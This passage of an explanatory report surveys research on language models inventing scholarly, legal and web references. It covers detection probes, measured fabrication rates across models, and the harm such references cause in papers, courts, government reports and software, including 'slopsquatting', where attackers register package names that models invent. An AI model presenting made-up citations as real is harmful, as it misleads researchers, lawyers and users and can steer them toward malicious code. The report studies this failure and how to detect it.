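Chen and colleagues tested each probe on topics absent from its training data, so the scores do not depend on memorising particular subjects. But a probe trained on one field was nearly useless on another, with AUCs between 0.46 and 0.59. This model seems to have no single signal that a reference is made up. Mistral-Small-24B, a model from another developer, showed more overlap between fields.

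These probes use the model's activity on each field of a reference that is already written, so they can flag an error but cannot prevent it. They may also rely partly on surface clues. The probe for years worked best at the second of the model's 64 layers, where the model has done little more than process the digits, so it could have learned that some years are wrong more often than others.

Chen and colleagues also looked for individual neurons that were more active in wrong fields. They found between 30 and 224 for each field, out of about 1.77 million. Amplifying the neurons for titles fourfold cut the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 4.7%. It also made every other field much less accurate, so much of the effect may have been general damage to the model.

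Switching the neurons off had less effect. Correct titles rose from 76.3% to 82.8% and correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%, but accuracy on years and venues fell slightly. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so each gain amounts to roughly six references and could be due to chance. Switching off the same number of random neurons made every field worse, which suggests that the selected neurons matter in some way. The experiment is better evidence that errors can be detected than that switching off neurons can remove them.

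Other probes work on whole passages as a model writes them. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on long answers to factual prompts, including some that called for citations and some about landmark court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 with web search labelled each name, date and citation as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with the labels in 84% of 50 cases.

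On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusts the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. These scores cover citations together with names, dates and other details. The better probe caught 72% of the made-up details when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones. In an answer with 160 real details and 40 made-up ones, it would catch about 29 of the 40 and wrongly flag 16 real ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be false.

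Probes don't always beat simpler measures, such as the probabilities a model gives to the tokens it writes. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), these probabilities detected errors better than the probe did in six of seven models with more than 410 million parameters. Obeso and colleagues found that probes did better on long answers, where a measure based on token probabilities scored 0.71. The length of the answer probably explains part of the difference. Many tokens in a long passage have low probability because a sentence can be phrased in several ways. In a short answer, low probability is more likely to reflect uncertainty about the fact.

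Probes have the advantage that they can work before the model has written anything. Zhong and colleagues examined open models that were about to name a paper's authors and found that the models' internal activity already reflected how often that paper had been cited. A system could use this to warn of an error in advance, but citation counts indicate only that an error is likely.

### Familiarity is not knowledge

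A model may have processed an author's name thousands of times without retaining the title of any of their papers. A signal that tracks only whether the name is familiar would then wrongly indicate that the model can name one, as apparently happened with Karpathy.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the gap between familiarity and knowledge in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The models had to identify athletes, cities, writers and musicians in one sentence each. Each category contained 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 made-up ones. Before the models began to answer, simple statistics of their internal activity separated the famous names from the made-up ones with an AUC of at least 0.95, even in the smallest model.

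The answers about famous athletes were much less reliable. Brzezinka sampled five answers for each athlete and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade them. Under strict grading, which also penalised answers cut off by the length limit, the smallest model got all five answers right for none of the 42 athletes and the largest for 19. Under more lenient grading, the figures were 6 and 33. The small models often identified the athlete correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. A made-up reference can similarly credit a real researcher with a paper that does not exist.

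Telling correct from incorrect answers about famous athletes was much harder than telling famous names from made-up ones. One probe reached an AUC of 0.93 on the largest model, but results varied widely between models and grading rules. Comparing the five sampled answers reached an AUC of up to 0.87 and was worse than internal activity at spotting made-up names, so the two approaches complement each other. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts wrong answers rather than unfamiliar names. Their best one, in an earlier Gemma model, reached an AUC of only 0.73.

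Familiarity can also influence which wrong answer a model gives. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that models that hallucinate tend to name something more familiar than the correct answer, such as a better-known film director. But fame alone does not explain the errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found fewer errors on questions about scientists when at least one of the candidates was very famous. In one GPT setting, the error rate fell from 10.9% to 5.1%. The paper attributes the errors to specific associations, such as those between a scientist and a field or an institution, which can override the question itself. Claude's answer about Karpathy fits both accounts, since it named a very famous paper from the field he is known for.

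### New topics, new models

Some of these signals carry over well to new subjects. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on general questions did just as well on medical ones, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.91 for Llama 3.3 70B. Brzezinka's probes also worked across categories. For example, one trained on athletes could usually detect made-up musicians. The large drops in performance involved cities, for which the question was worded differently. When Brzezinka used the same wording throughout, the probes detected made-up cities almost perfectly. A probe can thus fail because of a change in phrasing unrelated to what the model has learned. Chen and colleagues tested only computer science references, so their scores may not hold for law or medicine.

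Probes can also judge text written by other models. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on each of five models and tested it on answers written by the other four. The AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's AUC on its own model's answers, so one model could check another's output. The result also complicates the idea that a model can tell when it is inventing something. A model reading another's answer has no access to the internal activity that produced it, so the probe must be responding to the text and to what the reading model has learned. Much of what it detects may be how doubtful a name or citation looks to any well-trained model.

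The detection scores based on internal activity all come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, because outsiders cannot inspect the internal activity of commercial models. But they can ask commercial models whether they recognise a name. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of made-up names. These much newer models therefore still show false familiarity, although the test did not involve references.

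Even an accurate signal doesn't help if the model answers anyway. The models Brzezinka tested declined only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes, although two-thirds of those answers concerned obscure or made-up people. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), only two of the 26 models declined a substantial share of requests for references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, models produced hallucinated references even though they were told in the closed-book prompt to cite only papers they were confident exist.

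Developers can train models to act on such signals, or use software to stop an answer when a probe flags a likely hallucination. Obeso and colleagues tried the second approach with Llama 3.3 70B on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With the probe, it attempted fewer questions and got a larger share of them right, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers.

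## How often do models invent references when they cannot search?

In tests where models could not search, the share of hallucinated references has ranged from about 10% to more than 90%. Large models invent fewer references than small ones, and all models do better on famous works. The rate also depends on how researchers ask for references and how closely a reference must match a real work to count as real. In a biomedical test published in September 2026, 10–20% of requests to the best models produced a reference that the researchers could not find.

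### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o

The best-known early measurement, from April 2023, is in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023). Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on the same 42 topics, which were typical of first-year university essays, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit. Each prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. Walters and Wilder then looked up all 636 references in databases, library catalogues and publishers' websites. They counted a work as real if the title and authors matched or nearly matched, even if other details were wrong.

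| Type of work | Hallucinated by GPT-3.5 | Hallucinated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55% of 222 | 18% of 414 |
| Journal articles | 73% of 128 | 18% of 255 |
| Books | 23% of 78 | 8% of 126 |
| Book chapters | 70% of 10 | 70% of 23 |
| Websites | 50% of 6 | 10% of 10 |

Both models did much better on books than on chapters. The standard books on such broad topics are well known, whereas to cite a chapter the model must give the chapter's title and authors and also name the book it belongs to. More than half of GPT-3.5's hallucinated chapters were attributed to books that don't exist either. Among references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained a wrong detail, most often a year, volume or page number.

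GPT-4o had a similar overall rate two years later. In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked it for six literature reviews on mental disorders, each with at least 20 sources (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). It fabricated 20% of the 176 references it gave. The rate was 6% for major depression, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied much less.

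Narrowing the request to digital treatments raised the share of invented references for binge eating disorder from 17% to 46%. For body dysmorphic disorder the share fell from 32% to 24%, but that difference amounts to a few references and could easily be chance. Linardon and colleagues generated only one review per prompt, so a single unusual output could shift any of these rates. They also did not report whether search was switched off. The similarity between their results and GPT-4's 18% is weak evidence that progress had stalled, because they asked for four times as many sources on more specialised subjects.

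### Links and DOIs from memory

There is much less evidence about web addresses. In Walters and Wilder's test, GPT-3.5 attached a link to 18% of its hallucinated references but to only 5% of its real ones, so a link was no sign that a work existed. When the models gave a link for a real work, it led to that work 60% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 70% for GPT-4. These figures come from only about 30 links. Most later tests of web addresses, including the one by Rao and colleagues, mainly used products that can search.

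GPT-4o attached DOIs to 33 of the hallucinated references that Linardon and colleagues found. Of these DOIs, 21 led to a real but unrelated article and 12 did not work, so a check for dead links would have missed nearly two-thirds of them. Even when the cited article was real, 38% of the DOIs were wrong.

### Ten models and 69,557 references

M. Z. Naser, an engineer at Clemson University, ran a far larger test for *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, published in March 2026. It covered ten models and 101 topics in four fields. Software looked up each of the 69,557 references in three scholarly databases, CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and gave it a score from 0 to 100. The title made up 60% of the score, and the authors and year 20% each. The main results count a reference as hallucinated if it scored below 80, but the paper also gives rates for a threshold of 65:

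| Model | Hallucinated, threshold 80 | Hallucinated, threshold 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

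At the stricter threshold, the rate was lowest for language processing and AI, at 26.6%, and highest for structural engineering, at 50.1%. Biomedicine and climate science were in between, at about 40%. This order fits the idea that models do best on subjects with many freely available papers and much online discussion.

The lower threshold is probably closer to the truth. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 225 of the references, 75 from each of three groups. It judged all 75 confirmed references to be real, along with 71 of the 75 that scored between 65 and 79 and 8 of the 75 classified as hallucinated. The main results therefore count a large group of mostly real works as hallucinated. Moving the threshold to 65 cuts the overall rate from 42% to 17%, and even that may be slightly too high. However, the checker was itself a language model, and a work can exist even if the reference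 gets its year or authors wrong.

The test also left out the largest models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, so it mainly describes the cheaper ones.

### Why the rates do not add up

Half of the prompts that models had to answer from memory asked for the most important and influential ("seminal") papers on a topic, and the other half asked for significant advances from 2020 to 2025. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports hallucination rates of 55.0% for the seminal papers and 74.1% for the recent ones. Every model did worse on recent papers, perhaps because these papers have had less time to appear in training data.

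But these rates conflict with the table. If all the references had come from these two kinds of prompt, the overall rate would have to be between 55.0% and 74.1%, but it is 41.7%. The paper does not explain the gap.

Its appendix suggests a cause. In another set of prompts, the models received a list of candidate papers and had to choose five. The number of responses suggests that the table includes these. Each model gave 1,515 responses. The memory prompts account for 606 of them (101 topics, two wordings and three runs) and a control condition for 303, which leaves 606 for the lists. The memory prompts asked for at least eight papers and the list prompts for five, so about 62% of the references should have come from memory. If about 65% of those were hallucinated, midway between the two reported rates, and almost all the copied ones were real, the overall rate would be

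0.62 × 0.65 ≈ 0.40

which is close to the reported 41.7%.

If this explanation is right, the table combines references recalled from memory with references copied from the list, and at any given threshold it understates how often the models invented references from memory. The explanation also casts doubt on GPT-5-mini's first place. A model that gave eight papers from memory and five from the list each time would have produced about 7,900 references. Eight of the models came fairly close, but GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555. If it gave few references on the memory prompts, its low rate largely reflects copying. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 50.9% for the full-size GPT-5 in computer science, which also makes GPT-5-mini's 11.4% look doubtful.

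In the control condition, the models explained the same topics but were told not to cite any papers, authors or references. None of the 3,030 responses contained a formal reference. Naser concludes that requests for citations cause the hallucinations and that models have no intrinsic tendency to produce them. But the models were following an instruction, so the result leaves open what they would do if a question simply did not mention sources.

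The memory prompts, by contrast, told the models to cite only papers they were "confident exist" and to list at least eight. A model that was confident about only five had to break one of these rules. Both the request and the gaps in what a model has learned clearly contribute to invented references.

### Agreement between models

Hallucinated references tend to change from one attempt to the next, so Naser could test references without a database by checking whether they recurred. Of the titles that only one of the ten models produced, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of titles from two models and 95.6% of titles from three or more. Repeating a prompt with the same model also helped. Of the titles that appeared in only one of three runs, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

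Agreement on a title is probably weaker evidence than 95.6% suggests. If the figures include the list prompts, several models may have chosen the same real paper from the same list, which would not show that they remembered it. The effect is probably real, though, because Xu and colleagues also found that real references recurred more often than hallucinated ones across repeated runs. Its size will depend on which models are compared. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, compared with 15–25% for most pairs, so agreement between models from the same family is weaker evidence. The test also favours famous works, because it rejects real papers that only one model recalls.

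Naser also trained a classifier to detect hallucinated references from their text alone, using 27 features such as title length and number of authors. It reached an AUC of 0.876. When tested on a model absent from its training data, it averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini. Hallucinated references listed slightly fewer authors than real ones, and only 5% contained "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones.

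Such a classifier takes little compute to run and could select suspicious references for a proper search. But its training labels came from the threshold of 80, so many of the references labelled as hallucinated were probably real. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the format of entries copied from a list.

### Famous works are easier to recall

When Zhong and colleagues asked models who wrote particular papers, the models nearly always failed on rarely cited ones. For the most-cited papers, the error rate was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. After adjusting for field, year, title length and number of authors, the researchers found that each doubling of a paper's citations cut the odds of an error by about 35%. Suppose a model has an error rate of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) on papers with 10 citations. For papers with 640 citations, which is six doublings,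 the odds would be 19 × 0.65⁶, or about 1.4 to 1, giving an error rate of 59%.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* found that GPT-4.1's accuracy also rises with a paper's citation count, with a turning point at around 90 citations. Titles and first authors became reliable first. Journals, volumes and page numbers became reliable only at much higher citation counts, and years remained unreliable throughout. The result for years may not hold generally, since GPT-4 gave the right year for 84% of the real works in Walters and Wilder's test.

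The size of a topic's literature matters as well. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million scholarly works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Software compared every reference with real works and scored its accuracy and relevance, for a combined score of up to 1. For 16 open models of known size, the following equation fitted the scores best:

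score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

- P is the number of weights in the model, in billions.
- S is the number of scholarly works on the topic.
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The equation implies that a model with 70 billion weights should score about 0.35 on a topic with 10,000 works and 0.57 on one with a million. It also implies that a model needs about twice as many weights to score equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works. Model size and topic explain 60% of the variation in scores. Training accounts for some of the rest, as models of equal size differed by up to 0.23.

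Larger models also recalled less famous papers. Correct references from the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion. The software could not verify 42% of the smaller model's references and 13% of the larger one's. A Llama model with one billion weights gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book with different years. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored highest overall, got 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith co-founded the company that makes the checking software, but human reviewers agreed with the software in 94% of cases and found no hallucinated reference that it had accepted.

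Models hallucinate a larger share of the references they date to recent years. Xu and colleagues collected about 332,000 references in 40 areas of computer science from 13 models. Of the references dated 2000, 28% were hallucinated, and the share rose to 99% for those dated 2025. A model cannot recall a paper published after its training data ends, and papers published in the months before that point have had little time to be mentioned elsewhere.

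### Models from 2026

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* includes several recent large models. The table shows a selection:

| Model | Released | Verified | Partial match | Not found | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 34.8% | 2.9% | 10.2% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 75.8% | 9.4% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 77.6% | 3.5% | 18.5% | 0.3% |
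| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 32.7% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 45.4% | 10.7% | 43.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 0.8% | 9.6% | 89.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 34.6% | 14.8% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.1% | 17.0% | 35.9% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest share of references that could not be found, but it declined to give a reference about half the time. Of the references it did give, 21% could not be found, compared with 19% for Opus 4.6. Declining thus reduced the number of hallucinated references but did not make the remaining ones more reliable.

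How often a model abstains also varies between tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained only 2.6% of the time in this test. But in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026), it gave no specific references for 14 of 20 questions about the skin condition. ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave references for all 20, and at least half of the references in their worst answers were hallucinated.

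For the models of late 2026, there is indirect evidence from Thai law. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, gave 33 models the facts of 500 court cases and asked for a verdict, the reasoning and the sections of law that apply. A language model graded the answers out of 10 by the rules of the Thai bar examination. The models answered once from memory and once with the correct sections in the prompt:

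| Model | From memory | With the correct sections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 8.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.69 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 6.64 | 7.62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.92 | 6.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 2.57 |

The three commercial models lost less than a point when they worked from memory, which suggests that they recall Thai statutes well. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the open model that scored highest from memory, lost more than two points. These scores also depend on legal reasoning, so they don't measure how often models invent references. Statutes are also probably easier to recall than research papers, because courts and textbooks cite the important sections repeatedly.

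### Has the problem become smaller?

The same model can invent references at very different rates in different tests. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 14% in Xu and colleagues' test, 29% in Naser's main results and 44% in the biomedical test. Xu and colleagues' test covered computer science, checked only the references' titles and switched on search for some prompts. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 45% in Naser's test and 83% in the biomedical one. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) cites an earlier study that found a rate of only 7.9% for GPT-4o-mini, on references about hip fractures.

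*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 7.1% of 2,736 references on orthopaedics were hallucinated. It tested the standard version of ChatGPT and says that its prompts and use of browsing differed from those in the study it used for comparison, so 7.1% is not the rate for a model that cannot search.

Even the order of the models can change from one test to another. GPT-4o-mini did better than Claude Haiku 4.5 in Naser's test and much worse in the biomedical one. Some patterns recur, however. Xu and colleagues found the lowest rate for DeepSeek, a higher one for GPT-5 and a higher one still for Grok 4 Fast. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) found the same order in neurocritical care, with 27% for GPT-5.3, 50% for Grok-4 and a much lower rate for DeepSeek-V3, although the difference between GPT and Grok could be due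 to chance.

Comparisons within a single test are the best guide to the trend, and most show improvement. On the same topics, GPT-4 invented references at a third of the rate of GPT-3.5. In the biomedical test, the share of references that could not be found fell from 36% for GPT-4o to 14.5% for GPT-5.5, and from 54% for Claude 3 Haiku to 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models are not always better, however. Naser found that the rate of invented references rose from Claude Haiku 3.5 to 4.5 at both thresholds. In the biomedical test, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model released more than two years after GPT-4, produced almost no references that the researchers could fully verify.

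## Where do invented references end up, and what harm do they do?

Hallucinated references appear in scientific papers, court filings, government reports and requests to librarians. The largest audit so far estimates that about 147,000 of them entered four research archives in 2025. They are spread thinly over many papers, and moderators and journals miss most of them. Usually they waste readers' time and weaken trust in the work that cites them. Courts have also penalized lawyers for citing them. An attacker can register an invented web address or software package name and use it to reach other people's computers.

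### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 onwards. The papers came from arXiv and bioRxiv, where scientists post work before peer review; SSRN, a similar site for the social sciences and law; and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

Their software searched for each title in two scholarly databases and matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were news articles, websites, or titles that the software extracted badly. After GPT-4o-mini removed the non-academic entries and cleaned up the titles, 1.54% were still unmatched. The researchers looked these up in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if it had a clear record there or several papers cited a work with that title.

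An unmatched reference is not necessarily an invention, since people misspelled titles and cited obscure reports long before chatbots existed. Zhao and colleagues therefore do not label individual references. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treat that level as the normal rate of ordinary errors and attribute any later excess to language models:

hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before late 2022

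Suppose 1.0% of references were unmatched before ChatGPT and 1.4% are unmatched now. Out of a million references, about 4,000 would then be hallucinated, although nobody could say which ones. The estimates for August 2025 are:

| Archive | Hallucinated share | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

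The arXiv papers average about 30 references each, so 0.39% amounts to one hallucinated reference for every eight or nine papers. The 2025 total of 146,932 is based on the assumption that the trends up to August continued until December.

The method works only if nothing else raised the unmatched share. If the databases were slow to add new papers, for example, the share would rise towards the end of the period even without AI. But language models are the most likely main cause, because the excess is larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern appears between individual papers. Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound, because they checked only titles and would miss a real title with invented authors.

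The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest this reflects the arrival of AI search and research agents that compile bibliographies, but they did not test this. Growing use of language models may also explain why the count kept rising even though newer models generally invented fewer references in tests.

### Who cites them, and who gets the credit

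Zhao and colleagues found that the increase in invented references is spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1. Authors probably accept a model's suggestions, most of them real, without checking each one.

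These papers tended to have less experienced senior authors. Before 2023, those authors had published 62% fewer papers than comparable authors on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 they had largely caught up in annual output. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of invented references than those by large teams, perhaps because fewer people read the bibliography.

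Hallucinated references often credit people who do not seem to exist. When they credit real researchers, those researchers average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those credited in comparable real references. This fits the evidence that models tend to produce familiar names. The real references in the same papers also tend to credit prominent researchers, so models may be directing credit away from lesser-known ones even when every source exists.

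Screening catches only some hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and by August 2025 the share of hallucinated references in these was 4.5 times that in accepted papers. The moderators do not systematically check bibliographies, so they were probably reacting to other faults in the manuscripts. An estimated 78.8% of hallucinated references still got through. Journals did no better, as the researchers found when they traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, where 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Rates were clearly lower in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and higher in the least influential tenth, with no steady trend in between.

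### When a detector flags real works

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models did not lead to a source. After a reader's question prompted a recheck, İlter withdrew the figure that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026).

The original software read the citations from PDF files. Extracting text from a PDF often removes spaces, so a valid DOI could run into the word after it. The software then looked up the whole string, got no result and recorded the DOI as hallucinated. It also mistook fragments of tables for references, and it extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. None of the 939 citations it flagged was fabricated. They included 652 real works that it had correctly identified and 208 entries that did not correspond to any reference in the papers.

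For the new audit, İlter read the bibliographies from the source files that authors upload to arXiv. A failed database query now counted as "not checked" rather than as evidence that the work did not exist. İlter reviewed 326 doubtful references individually, with help from Claude, and found 13 fabrications among 9,012 scholarly references, or 0.14%. Nine of them combined parts of real publications. One credited a real AI system to "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa", who had nothing to do with it. Two carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so the number led to a real paper on the right subject.

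Automatic checks were poor at finding these cases. The first pass marked 49 references as possible fabrications, but only five were fabricated. It classed the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. A high share of false warnings is expected when fabrications are rare. If 14 references in 10,000 are invented and a tool wrongly flags 1% of the real ones, it will flag about 100 real works and at most 14 invented ones. Roughly seven in eight of its warnings will then be false.

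In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) found similar weaknesses in five available checking tools. The tools gave useful early warnings, but they misread references, relied on databases with gaps and returned inconsistent results.

The re-audit does not undermine the larger count. Zhao and colleagues subtract the rate from before ChatGPT, which removes any extraction error that stays constant over time, and they read source files for 61% of the arXiv papers. Their arXiv rate of 0.39% is nearly three times İlter's, but 11 of the 13 fabricated references İlter found came from two papers, so a different set of 50 papers could easily have given a much higher or lower rate. İlter's stated margin of error, 0.08% to 0.25%, is too narrow because it treats each reference as independent.

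### Courts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a database of court decisions involving hallucinated material since April 2025. It held 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) profiled him on 23 November 2026 in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. A case usually qualifies only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content, but the database also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

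The number of cases grew steeply until the end of 2025, as Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) describes, but has since fallen. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Courts often rule long after a filing, so the latest counts may still rise. The database also cannot include hallucinated references that nobody noticed.

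Counts for Britain are much smaller. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one of them, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented.

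Prosecutors have made the same mistake. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at age 11. Her written reasons cited a 2024 appeal decision, *R v J*, three times. The CPS disclosed the reasons in October, and the boy's lawyers found that no such decision existed. The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real case from 2009.

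*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reported that the High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but let the decision stand. The judges concluded that the legal principles in her reasons were not wrong, whatever their supposed source. They did not say where the citation had come from. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer to an internet search.

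A few months earlier, the CPS had admitted citing two non-existent authorities in an extradition case. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* describes how a junior barrister carried them over from one document to the next, and nobody noticed them when the court first considered the appeal. The CPS accepted that generative AI might have been the source but blamed the failure to check, Law Gazette reported. The false authorities changed neither outcome, but both cases show how easily several people can miss an invented decision. The other side's lawyers must then spend time and their client's money looking for it.

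### Government reports and library desks

In May 2025 the US government published a report on children's health, known as the MAHA report after the slogan "Make America Healthy Again". The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she had not written the paper credited to her. The White House spoke of "formatting issues" and replaced the references. Some of the original web addresses contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to citations, which suggests that someone had used ChatGPT for at least part of the bibliography.

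Later that year, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay the Australian government part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report on the country's welfare system. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed the use of GPT-4o in the corrected version and said that its recommendations were unaffected. Readers of such a report cannot easily tell whether the evidence came before the recommendations or was added afterwards.

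Libraries deal with people who look for the invented works. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books. Only five were real, and the others were made-up novels credited to well-known writers such as Isabel Allende. The freelance writer who compiled the list had used AI and had not checked the result.

Archives have a harder task, because many of their documents exist in a single copy and appear in no public catalogue. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Scientific American in late 2025 that about 15% of the reference questions her library received by email came from ChatGPT, and that some of them cited non-existent books or records. She said staff found it much harder to prove that a unique record does not exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross has also warned that chatbots invent archival references.

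### Names that anyone can register

Unlike an invented journal article, an invented web address can become real. If a model sends people to a domain that nobody owns, anyone can buy it and put up a page that imitates the one they expected. The same applies to software packages, the ready-made code that programmers download from public registries. If a model recommends a package that does not exist, an attacker can publish harmful code under that name, and the next person who follows the same recommendation will install it. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting".

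The attack only works if models repeat their inventions. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented more than 205,000 different names. When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts that had led to an invented package ten times each, 43% of the invented names appeared every time. An attacker could therefore find a promising name by asking a model the same question a few times.

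Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current coding tools, many of which can search a registry before they install anything. The problem has persisted, though. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered an invented package name to keep attackers from taking it. By then, AI-written instructions to install the package had spread to more than 200 code repositories as people copied one another's files.

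Web addresses carry a similar risk. In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked models of the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to the websites of 50 well-known brands. The answers contained 97 different domains. The right brand owned 64 of them, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. The other 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or inactive. A criminal could have bought some of these and set up a false login page, and checking whether the link worked would not have exposed it. The 29% is a share of distinct domains, not of answers, and Netcraft did not measure how often people follow such links.

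### New rules

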